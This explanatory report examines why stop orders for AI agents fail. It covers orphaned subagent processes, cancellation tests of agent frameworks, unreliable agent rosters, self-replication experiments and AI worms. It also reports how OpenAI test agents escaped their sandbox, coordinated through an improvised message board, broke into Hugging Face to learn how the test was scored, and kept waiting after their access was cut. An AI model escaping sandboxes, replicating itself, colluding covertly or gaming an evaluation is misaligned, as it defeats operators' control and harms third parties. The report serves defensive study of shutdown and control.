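theQuert, in *cc-reaper*, offers a clean-up tool for the same problem. It describes leftover Claude Code subagents and related programs that often take up 200 to 400 megabytes of memory each, and more than 7 gigabytes in total over a day. At that size, 7 gigabytes would be roughly 18 to 35 leftover processes. Another user reported in *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026) that every use of a subagent left an instance behind until the computer crashed. This user was running Claude Code inside Cursor, a code editor with its own agents, and a reply suspected Cursor's terminal.

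Many leftovers are not agents. For each subagent, Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, starts a new set of tool servers, which are small programs that connect an agent to outside services such as databases. When the subagent finishes, Codex shuts down the subagent's shell processes but leaves the tool servers running, according to *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026). A tool server has no model and mostly waits for requests, so it is less worrying than a surviving subagent, but it may still hold an open connection to a service.

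A user of Antigravity, Google's code editor for agents, described a similar leak in *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*. The user noticed it because one orphaned database server took up about 65 megabytes, while the others took up only 2 or 3 each. Orphaned processes that use few resources can go unnoticed for much longer.

Commands started by an agent can also keep running after the application closes. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user closed Cursor and found that several test runs now had init as their parent process and were still using a lot of processing power. None of these reports gives a failure rate, because nobody counted the sessions that ended cleanly.

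Some processes are meant to outlive whatever started them. Anthropic's *agent view* explains that Claude Code's background sessions keep running after the user closes the screen that lists them. OpenClaw leaves subagents running when their parent finishes or times out. A clean-up tool that kills every process whose original parent has exited could therefore destroy work that somebody wanted.

### Stopping a whole set of processes

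Linux can stop related processes together by sending a signal to their process group. A new process joins its parent's group and stays in it when the parent dies, so the signal can also reach orphans. Pressing Ctrl+C in a terminal sends such a signal. But a process can leave the group by starting its own, as programs that run in the background usually do.

Control groups are harder to leave than process groups. A new process starts in its parent's control group and needs the right permissions to move itself out. Recent versions of Linux can kill everything in a control group with one command, including processes that are just starting. Suppose an agent's program and its descendants make up 12 processes, and three of them have started their own process groups. A signal to the original process group reaches only nine, while killing the control group reaches all 12.

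Linux also lists the processes in each control group. On a single machine, this list is close to the complete roster that a stop order needs, because it does not depend on parent processes reporting their children. But it misses work that an agent hands to a program outside the group. If the agent asks a job scheduler to run a command, the new process is the scheduler's child and starts in the scheduler's group.

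Programs that do not use control groups need other ways to clean up leftover processes. processx, a package for running other programs from the R programming language, documents five for processes that might outlive an R session. One uses a Linux setting that sends a process a signal when its parent dies, but processes do not inherit this setting, so a grandchild can still survive. Another uses a separate supervisor process, which can clean up even if R crashes.

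### Orphaned calls on other machines

No single operating system can track every process descended from an agent once the agent starts work on another computer. Programmers first ran into this problem with remote procedure calls, in which a program on one machine runs a procedure on another and waits for the result. If the caller's machine crashes, the procedure can keep running with no program waiting for its result. The caller may then restart and repeat the call, so the same work runs twice.

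Nelson's 1981 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Remote Procedure Call*, defines an orphan as a remote call with an ancestor on a crashed machine. It describes three main ways to remove orphans: extermination, reincarnation and expiration. Nelson worked out algorithms for them but had not implemented them.

In Nelson's main example, machine A calls machine B. To do the work, B calls C twice, and C calls D to handle one of those calls. B also makes a separate call to A. If B crashes, it leaves two orphans on C, one on D and one on A.

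With extermination, B kills these orphans before it returns to normal work. Each machine keeps two lists in storage that survives a crash, one of the machines it has called and one of the machines that have called it. When B restarts, it tells A and C to abort everything they are doing for it. C passes the order on to D but doesn't abort calls unrelated to B. B then reports its crash to the machines that had called it.

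This works only if no machine is ever missing from the lists. B therefore has to write down C's name before sending the first call, and C has to write down B's name before accepting it. A missing name can leave an orphan running, while an outdated one only causes an unnecessary message. A program for AI agents could follow the same rule by recording where a subagent will run before starting it.

Extermination adds almost no work during normal operation, because a machine usually has to update its list only the first time it calls another machine. Nelson considered recording every call separately, which would make orphans easier to find, but judged that this would probably add too much overhead because each call would require a write to storage. Recovery is harder if several machines crash together. If A and B both restart and each waits for the other to finish recovering, neither will finish.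 Nelson's solution was to have them continue without waiting and pass along a list of recovering machines, so that they do not keep sending each other the same orders.

Reincarnation divides time into numbered epochs and needs no list of calls. A restarted machine announces a new epoch to all the others, which then kill any remote work left from the old one. This also kills healthy work that had nothing to do with the crash. In a gentler version, each machine first tries to find the caller and kills the work only if it can't. Both versions depend on the announcement arriving, so a machine cut off from the network may keep running old work until it reconnects.

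Expiration gives each remote call a time limit, which the machine doing the work enforces. If the limit is ten minutes, a restarted caller can wait slightly longer than that, and its old calls will have ended. The extra time allows for inaccurate clocks, since a clock that runs 1 per cent slow takes about ten minutes and six seconds to count ten minutes. Short limits interrupt long jobs unless the caller can extend them, but long limits let orphans run longer.

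Expiration suits a deliberate stop better than extermination does, because a time limit works even if the parent agent never restarts. In Nelson's algorithm, extermination begins when the crashed machine restarts, but an operator who shuts down a parent agent may never restart it.

### Six agent frameworks under test

The best measurements of work that outlives a stop in agent software come from Khan's tests of six frameworks. Each test was a small program that included a pause, cancellation, timeout or resumption. Functions standing in for the agent's tools added a line to a log at the point where the real tool would have acted, for instance by sending an email. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, so each test had a yes-or-no answer. He got the same answers in at least three separate computing environments.

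In this table, "yes" means that the framework failed the test:

| Framework and version | Acts on one branch while another awaits approval | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | Yes |
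| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no approval step before actions | Not tested | Yes | Acts past the deadline, then reports the timeout |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LangGraph.js is a version of LangGraph for the programming language JavaScript, so the six frameworks represent five independent designs.

**Cancellation.** Python programs often run a slow tool in a worker thread, which is a separate line of execution within the same process. The failure then happens in three steps:

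1. The framework hands the tool call to a worker thread and waits for the result.
2. The operator cancels the run. The framework stops waiting and reports the cancellation.
3. The worker thread finishes the call, and the email goes out.

Python can interrupt code that is written to pause while it waits and then resume. Khan tested three Python frameworks with such code, and all three cancelled it cleanly. Node, the system that runs LangGraph.js, could not interrupt even this kind of code. An operator can't tell from the stop button whether the running tool can be interrupted.

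The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan applied one from outside, and the action still took effect after the deadline. CrewAI kept the caller waiting until the late action had finished and only then reported the timeout. OpenAI's kit avoids the problem because it does not allow its own time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt.

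When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it reruns the interrupted step from the beginning. Its documentation mentions this. If the step sent an email before asking for approval, it sends the email again. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's kit record completed work and did not repeat it.

An agent can request two actions at once, such as a refund that needs approval and an email that does not. All five frameworks with an approval step paused only the branch waiting for approval and let its sibling branch act. If the person then rejected the plan, the email had already been sent. Khan varied the pause in LangGraph from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs at each of five settings, and the sibling branch acted in every run, so a quick answer would not help.

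Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out where this happens. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval. A paused LangGraph run therefore does stop, but only after finishing the current step.

Khan also tested real models on three tasks chosen because they tended to trigger the problem. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 of 300 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 of 300 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none of 300 with DeepSeek's model. This happened every time a model requested the sensitive action together with another tool call, in large part because the set-up always put the approval request on one branch and the sensitive action on the other.

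The problem appears less common in ordinary work. Khan examined 71 batches of tool calls from someone else's customer service benchmark, all containing sensitive actions. None combined a sensitive action with a harmless lookup, but GPT-4o requested two or more sensitive actions at once in 9 of its 52 batches. All these models are older than the current leading ones, so the rates may not apply to those.

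Khan also searched public issue trackers and found 13 reports of similar failures, two of them about cancellation. In one of those two, a LlamaIndex task ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out, although LlamaIndex passed Khan's own timeout test. The reports show that such failures happen outside experiments, but they don't establish how often.

Better software for long-running jobs solves only part of this problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that records each completed step so that a job can survive a crash. Temporal did not repeat completed actions, but a job that sent no heartbeats could still act after a cancellation, because Temporal notifies a job of a cancellation only when the job sends a heartbeat. The same job stopped cleanly when it did send heartbeats. Temporal's documentation describes this limit.

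### Blocking the action instead of the process

Khan's fix, a program called SoundGate, lets an orphan keep running but prevents it from doing anything that matters. Before a tool acts, it must request permission from SoundGate with the run's number and a label for the action. SoundGate denies the request if somebody has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if it has already allowed the same action. If the action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until a person decides.

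This blocked every failure that Khan tried to repair in the six frameworks. When he repeated the 1,200 runs with real models, no action got through during a pause. In a separate trial of 20 customer service conversations, SoundGate allowed all 20 legitimate changes that the agent tried to make, typically delaying each by about one millisecond.

SoundGate protects only the tools that developers connect to it, so a tool they forget to connect can bypass it. To prevent this, Khan also used Linux to block every network connection except the one to SoundGate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly instead of acting unnoticed. Actions through files or other local channels need separate restrictions. SoundGate also can't recall an action it has already allowed.

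An incomplete roster remains a problem because SoundGate cancels by run number. If an unlisted subagent has its own run number, cancelling its parent's run would not stop it. Tools do not act when they cannot reach SoundGate, so switching it off instead would block every connected agent, listed or not, but would also block all legitimate work.

### When the list of running agents is wrong

An operator looking for orphans will probably start with the product's own list of running agents. User reports about Cursor show that such a list can omit agents that are still running and include ones that are not.

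In *Zombie "Working" subagent tasks cannot be stopped or dismissed*, Cassio_Sasaya reported that Cursor displayed subagents as working after they had ended. Their transcripts recorded a successful finish, and no matching processes were running. Neither the "Stop All" button nor restarting Cursor cleared them. The suggested cause is only a guess, since an AI agent helped diagnose the fault, but a Cursor employee replied that the company's own developers had run into the problem the week before. In *Subagent panel stuck on "Starting up"; Stop All does nothing*, another user described three subagents that stayed on the list for hours after returning their results.

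*Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state* describes the opposite error. Cursor labelled subagents as stopped as soon as they started, but an employee explained that in most cases they were still working. One user could tell because new files kept appearing in the project. For several people, the label was correct again after they removed a script they had set to run whenever a subagent started.

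A mistaken "stopped" label can also lead someone to create another agent. The employee warned users not to interrupt or prompt the main agent again, because this could start a duplicate subagent while the first was still working.

Opening a running subagent in Cursor can make the main chat show it as completed, as Artemonim reported in *Subagents false complete*. Cursor's support staff reproduced the fault and advised users to rely on the subagent's own screen instead. But in the reports of subagents wrongly labelled as stopped, that screen often showed only "Loading Chat", so users could not check the status there either.

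Ordinary commands have the same problem. In *1.7.11*, a user stopped a Cursor agent and saw the word "Cancelled", but the script it had started kept running until it finished. In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a user reported that Antigravity still listed commands as running after they appeared to have finished, though processes left over from them were still active and using a lot of processing power. The same thing happened with three different models, which suggests that the fault was in Antigravity.

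During a stop order, a false "stopped" label is more dangerous than a false "running" label, because the operator may move on while an agent is still acting. False "running" labels cause harm less directly, by keeping dead agents on the list so that the operator never sees it reach zero and may start to ignore the remaining entries, even when one of them is real. A product could reduce both errors by checking each label against the process itself and its recent tool calls, and it should show the agent's state as unknown if these conflict.

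### Agents that come back after a restart

A correct "stopped" label can become false later, because some programs restart work that has ended. Linux's mechanism for adopting orphaned processes exists partly to support such restarts. Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* explains that a program managing other processes may need to know when one of them ends so that it can restart that process.

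When OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, restarts, it revives recently interrupted subagents from their saved transcripts without a new instruction. A normal shutdown marks the interrupted sessions. After a sudden kill, the mark may be missing, so the gateway instead checks that the session still identifies the subagent that was running and that no newer run has replaced it.

A revived subagent keeps its original task and session. A roster that lists agents by session would show it under the same entry as before, so an operator who had marked it as stopped might not notice that it was running again. OpenClaw tries to notify whoever requested the task, but this may not be the person who gave the stop order.

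If OpenClaw has to revive the same subagent repeatedly within a short time, it leaves a permanent note on the session and does not revive that subagent after later restarts. This prevents endless crashes, but it does not help an operator who kills the gateway once and expects its subagents to stay stopped.

Stopping a revived parent can also leave its children running. For some recovered runs, OpenClaw cancels the children only if the parent is still active and accepts the stop, so it does not cancel them if the parent is already finishing when the order arrives. It is safer to stop the subagents with the `/stop` command before shutting down the gateway.

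Restarts can repeat actions as well as revive agents. Khan found that when LangGraph crashed while saving its progress, one computer reran a completed step after restarting and another did not, even though both crashed at the same point. Several other developers reproduced the repeated action on different computers.

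## Copies that no record shows

A restarted agent returns under its existing roster entry, but a copy may have no entry or may share the original's, so an operator can check the whole roster without finding it. People use "copy" to mean at least four things, and each can be missed in a different way.

### Four kinds of copy

| Kind of copy | What it needs before it can act | Trace it normally leaves | Missing trace that makes it unlogged |
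|---|---|---|---|
| Another instance of the same model | Loaded weights, a program, computing time and credentials | An entry in a list of sessions and a charge for using the model | The record of its start |
| A duplicate of the weights file | Hardware that can load it, a program and credentials | A large file transfer and less free disk space | The record of the transfer |
| A restored snapshot of an agent's state | A machine and access to a model; the snapshot often includes the program and credentials | An entry on the platform that restored it | The record of the restoration |
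| A successor that receives an agent's notes | The notes, a capable model, a program, computing power and credentials | An entry for its own start | The record of the handover |

Another instance of the model is usually the easiest copy to find, because whoever runs the model normally charges for its use. But if 30 agents share one account, a thirty-first only makes the bill slightly larger.

A duplicate of the weights file does nothing until somebody loads it. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that copying the file takes few resources and produces an exact duplicate, so a file's contents can't show whether it is the original. A fingerprint computed from the file can identify the model, but every copy has the same fingerprint. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and OpenAI found an extra one when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

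A snapshot saves the state of an agent or a whole machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used snapshots for convenience. After an agent had set up a copy on a new machine, they saved that machine and started the next experiment from the saved version. A restored agent may have the same name and credentials as the original, and then the services it uses can't easily tell the two apart.

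Restoring a snapshot can also undo a stop order. Suppose a backup system saves an agent at 11:00, the agent acknowledges a stop order and halts at 12:00, and somebody restores the backup at 13:00. The restored agent has its task list from 11:00 and no record of the order, while the roster still correctly shows that the original agent acknowledged it. If the operator had also revoked the agent's credentials at 12:00, the restored agent could not have used the ones saved in the backup.

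A successor can continue an agent's work from notes, without the agent's weights or history. The notes may be a short text file, and the successor may run on another company's model. Even if the successor's start is on record, an operator who doesn't know about the handover has no reason to think the stop order applies to it.

An agent that can't reach its own weights file might instead train a new model on its own output. Hintze tested this with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file). After about two days on one high-end AI chip, the new model had recovered about a third of the original model's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Hintze concludes that large models can't feasibly copy themselves this way for now.

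### What the hardware limits

If one loaded model needs 8 accelerators, a data centre with 1,000 accelerators can hold at most 125 loaded copies. Making more copies of the model's file doesn't raise that limit, because a model has to be loaded before it can answer anything.

But each loaded copy can serve many agents at once. An agent needs the model only while the model is producing text for it, and may spend most of its time waiting for commands to finish or people to reply. Suppose each loaded copy can write 4,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second. Each agent receives 40 tokens per second, but only for a tenth of the time, so it uses 4 per second on average. The data centre could then support

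$$125 \times \frac{4{,}000}{40 \times 0.1} = 125{,}000 \text{ agents.}$$

These rates are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If the agents needed the model only 1 per cent of the time, the same accelerators could support 1.25 million. An agent uses no accelerator while it sleeps until a timer wakes it, so storage limits the number of sleeping agents. The hardware limits total output more firmly, to 500,000 tokens per second however many agents share it.

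Smaller models also need fewer accelerators. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, on two accelerators and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B on one. A thousand accelerators of the kinds they used could therefore hold 500 copies of the larger model or 1,000 of the smaller.

Some agents run on machines that have no accelerators. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Its copies on less powerful machines sent their requests to a model on another machine the worm had taken over. An inspector who counted the accelerators on that network would have missed those copies. Switching off the machine with the model would presumably have stopped them from planning further attacks, unless they could reach another model.

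### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can keep count of the copies. Licences generally allow people to make more copies without reporting them. Download figures are a poor estimate of the number of copies, because one company may download the file once and load it on a thousand machines, while another may download it every night for an automatic test and delete it afterwards.

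Nobody can recall the copies either. A car maker can recall a faulty model because registration offices record who owns each car, but nobody keeps such a list for weights files. The developer can take the file off a website, which stops new downloads from there but leaves every existing copy in place.

A developer that keeps its weights private can close a customer's account or withdraw the model for everyone. Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model in their worm and ran it on the machines the worm had taken over, so no AI company could have stopped the worm by refusing service or limiting requests.

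Public weights also make unauthorised copies harder to trace. In most of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from its own machine. In a smaller number, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, which the researchers had not suggested. An operator watching for large transfers out of the original machine would have missed those copies, and each would have looked like an ordinary download to Hugging Face.

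A roster for an open-weight model can't list everywhere the weights exist, but an organisation can list the agents it runs and the credentials it has given them.

### Early tests of self-replication

Pan and colleagues claimed in 2024 that AI systems had already passed a "self-replicating red line". Air and colleagues cite a 2025 follow-up in which an agent using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts. The agent already had access to the target machine, so the result shows that it could install and start a model, but not that it could find somewhere new to run.

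RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-replication into smaller tasks that cover obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new hardware and staying there. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

That score is generous because it counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time has about a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. RepliBench also never required a model to complete the whole sequence in one run.

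Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The chance of a model completing the whole replication process could be lower, since an agent with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four about 13 per cent of the time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that the gains appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. Transformer adds that models still struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources.

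Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), tested eight models in a controlled command-line environment. The models completed the task in 26 of 40 model-task pairs, or 65 per cent.

### Complete replication in 2026

Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, put the whole sequence into one test. An agent had to break into a second machine, copy a model and its program there, and start the model. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests. The percentages below leave out runs in which the model refused the task:

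| Model running the agent | Runs | Gained full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7 per cent of all runs. The figure of 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 is for copying the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, because the agent had no access to Claude's own. The researchers included Claude to estimate what open-weight models might manage once they catch up.

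Success rates rose quickly between versions. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs on the same test. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4.

Breaking in was often easier than some of the steps that followed. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 30 runs gained full control of the target, but only 15 of those started the subagent meant to do the copying. Most later failures came from transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of space in their context windows.

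Failed runs can also leave copies of the weights behind. With Qwen3.6-27B, the weights reached the target in 27 runs, but the model started in only 16. A list of running agents would not include the copies from the other 11 runs.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. Starting from saved copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, they got a second generation in 9 per cent of runs and a third in 6 per cent. In a separate demonstration, an agent using Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy received the original instructions and launched the next attack without human help. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. This one successful chain shows that such copying is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often it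 would succeed.

These targets were easy because the researchers built each with one simple flaw and none of the usual extra defences, and told the agent where to find them. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the real internet is the likely bottleneck, but they did not test this at scale.

Guan and colleagues tested their worm on a larger, isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent of the network, and reached as many as seven generations. They did not try to help it hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the result as better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can spread unnoticed.

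In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic tested whether models could spread across much cheaper hardware, namely internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

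The larger model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that these tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match that performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They thought small replicators carrying their own weights might follow soon after.

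All these experiments measure what an agent can do when told to replicate. Transformer reports that AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested attempted it under operational pressure, so circumstances alone may prompt an attempt. People can also release self-replicating agents on purpose.

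### Could anyone shut down a population of copies?

Reid and colleagues argue that no party could enforce a shutdown across a population of agents that had begun rogue replication on the open internet. Agents there can delegate work to one another and run for long periods, and no central body has the authority to order them all to stop. An organisation might believe it had retired its agents while copies kept running as a "shadow population", and others could still attribute the copies' actions to that organisation.

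Reid and colleagues suggest limiting the number of agents, their resources and their total spending, and choosing models that are not capable enough to replicate. The limits are most useful while the agents depend on the organisation's accounts. A spending limit does not restrain a copy that runs on somebody else's machine, and Guan and colleagues point out that a worm using stolen computing power can spread at no extra cost to the attacker. Reid and colleagues accept that the problem is at the edge of what an organisation deploying agents can control.

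Their argument about authority is convincing, but it doesn't follow that nobody could stop the spread. The owner of a network can isolate infected machines, repair their flaws and revoke stolen credentials without anyone else's permission. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that these measures still work against an adaptive worm. If enough owners acted, the population might die out. It would be hard to know when it had, because each owner could check only its own machines and nobody would have a roster covering them all.

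It is also uncertain whether such a population could sustain itself. Let $n$ be the average number of attempts a copy makes before somebody removes it, and $p$ the chance that each attempt succeeds. Each copy then produces on average

$$R = np$$

new copies, and the population tends to grow only if $R$ is greater than 1. At the 33 per cent success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, each copy would need more than three attempts. At 6 per cent, the rate for the third generation of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, it would need at least 17.

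Time alone might not prevent this. Air and colleagues found that a replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts would take about 9 to 17 hours if failures took as long as successes. They cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. But the laboratory success rates apply only when a vulnerable machine with enough accelerator memory is available, and only a small share of servers on the internet have suitable hardware. If a copy found only two such machines before somebody removed it, even a 33 per cent success rate would give an $R$ of about 0.67, and the population would shrink.

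Hintze argues that a current large model would be easy to detect if it spread covertly, because it needs so much storage and computing power. Air and colleagues are less confident, since large transfers and newly started models are routine at companies that work with AI. Small models could run on far more machines, but they were less reliable in Zhou and Freeman's tests.

Zhou and Freeman also expect replication on household devices to be slow, with the population taking days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy could become 1,024 in a month. Defenders would have time to respond if they noticed early, but many owners of smart ovens and television boxes never check what is running on them. Anthropic therefore recommends securing devices against such replicators while preparing for a world where "they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could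 soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). The evidence so far is a better reason to prepare for that world than to expect it, because the experiments used simplified tests or deliberately vulnerable machines.

### What a stop order has to cover

An operator doesn't have to decide how many agents a group of copies amounts to before stopping them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that starts 17 copies of itself and ask whether the result is one agent or 18. The answer matters when the law has to decide which AI caused some harm. A stop order, however, has to cover anything that can still act, whether or not it counts as the same agent as the one that acknowledged the order. That includes a saved agent with working credentials that a backup system will restore that night.

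## What the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident showed about counting agents

In July 2026, OpenAI had to find and stop some of its own agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on machines meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. They left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the test was scored.

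On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a dated account of its response. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. They did not investigate OpenAI's response, so the figures for the shutdown come from OpenAI alone.

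### From a single agent to tens of thousands

The first accounts did not make clear how many agents were involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed "an autonomous AI agent system", which could contain any number of agents. Headlines referred to one agent, as in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), or one model, as in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), although OpenAI had named a combination of models. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) also described several models under a headline about one.

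Hugging Face could not easily have counted the agents from its side. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but one agent could have caused them all, or 700 agents about 24 each. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* describes actions spread across many short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. One agent moving between sandboxes might have left much the same traces as many agents with one sandbox each.

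METR could do better because OpenAI gave it the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions:

| Group | Number | Basis for the number |
|---|---:|---|
| Agents launched in the ExploitGym tests | Tens of thousands | OpenAI redacted the exact figure |
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 | A text search of transcripts for the board's address found 1,196 |
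| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 | An AI model classified the transcripts |

Agents that were supposed to work alone improvised the message board by leaving each other notes in a shared service that supplied them with software. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July.

The figure of 700 is the least certain of the three. It includes agents that only prepared for the attack, such as by looking for exposed Hugging Face credentials, and METR did not check every classification by hand. Outsiders also cannot work out how common this behaviour was because of the redaction. The share of agents that used the board would be 6 per cent if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, but 1.5 per cent if it launched 80,000.

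The number of agents involved also changed quickly during the attack. OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them found the board. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. A list of attackers made early that morning would have been missing most of them by the afternoon.

### Three weeks from the first alert to a stop

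OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; they judge that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the shared service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
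| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its own agents |

The staff on call let the run continue on 27 June even though they had found the agents. They had traced the alert to the right test and knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but they didn't think this was a reason to stop the run.

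The response in July was stronger, and rebuilding the service wiped the message board. But the people leading the response did not know about the board or did not grasp its significance. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. But it had trained the model behind most of the attack during the weeks the old board existed. Once the tests resumed, agents running that model made a new board within about a day.

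Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI largely accepts this account. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have" done so.

OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until about a week after the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Neither company had linked the attack to OpenAI's agents from its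 own records alone.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but could not confirm it. All eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had ended by early that day, yet the intrusion continued into 13 July, so stopping the coordinators was evidently not enough to end it.

Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access on 13 July. At least two of them were still running afterwards and decided to wait for access to return.

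### A shutdown that took ten days

OpenAI's responders began stopping the active tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. They began disabling ExploitGym at the same time but did not fully block new launches until 20 July. A run could therefore have started after others had stopped, though OpenAI does not report whether any did.

The shutdown then widened in stages:

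| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed |
|---|---|
| 20 July | 6 workloads and 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and 311 storage areas they had used for messages |
| By 23 July | All workloads of the internal model family, according to reports at the time; OpenAI also locked down the weights |
| 25 July | All training and use of the internal model and of models derived from it |
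| 29 July | A further checkpoint from the same model family |

A workload is a job running on the company's computers. OpenAI's researchers had not started the six workloads, so a list of the tests they had launched would have omitted them. Any agent with access to one of the 22 accounts could have used it, though the accounts were not themselves agents. Responders had to search the systems directly to find both the workloads and the accounts.

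The checkpoint found on 29 July is the clearest case of a wrong completion report. For six days, OpenAI had a report that every workload of the model family had shut down, while one saved version of the model was still available for use. OpenAI describes this checkpoint as "low-traffic", so a search that began with the busiest models would have reached it late, and tracking total activity would hardly have revealed it. OpenAI does not say how it found the checkpoint, and it does not connect the checkpoint to any harm.

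It is also unclear what training and use remained to be stopped on 25 July if all workloads had stopped by 23 July. The later order covered derived models, which may explain the difference, but the report does not state this.

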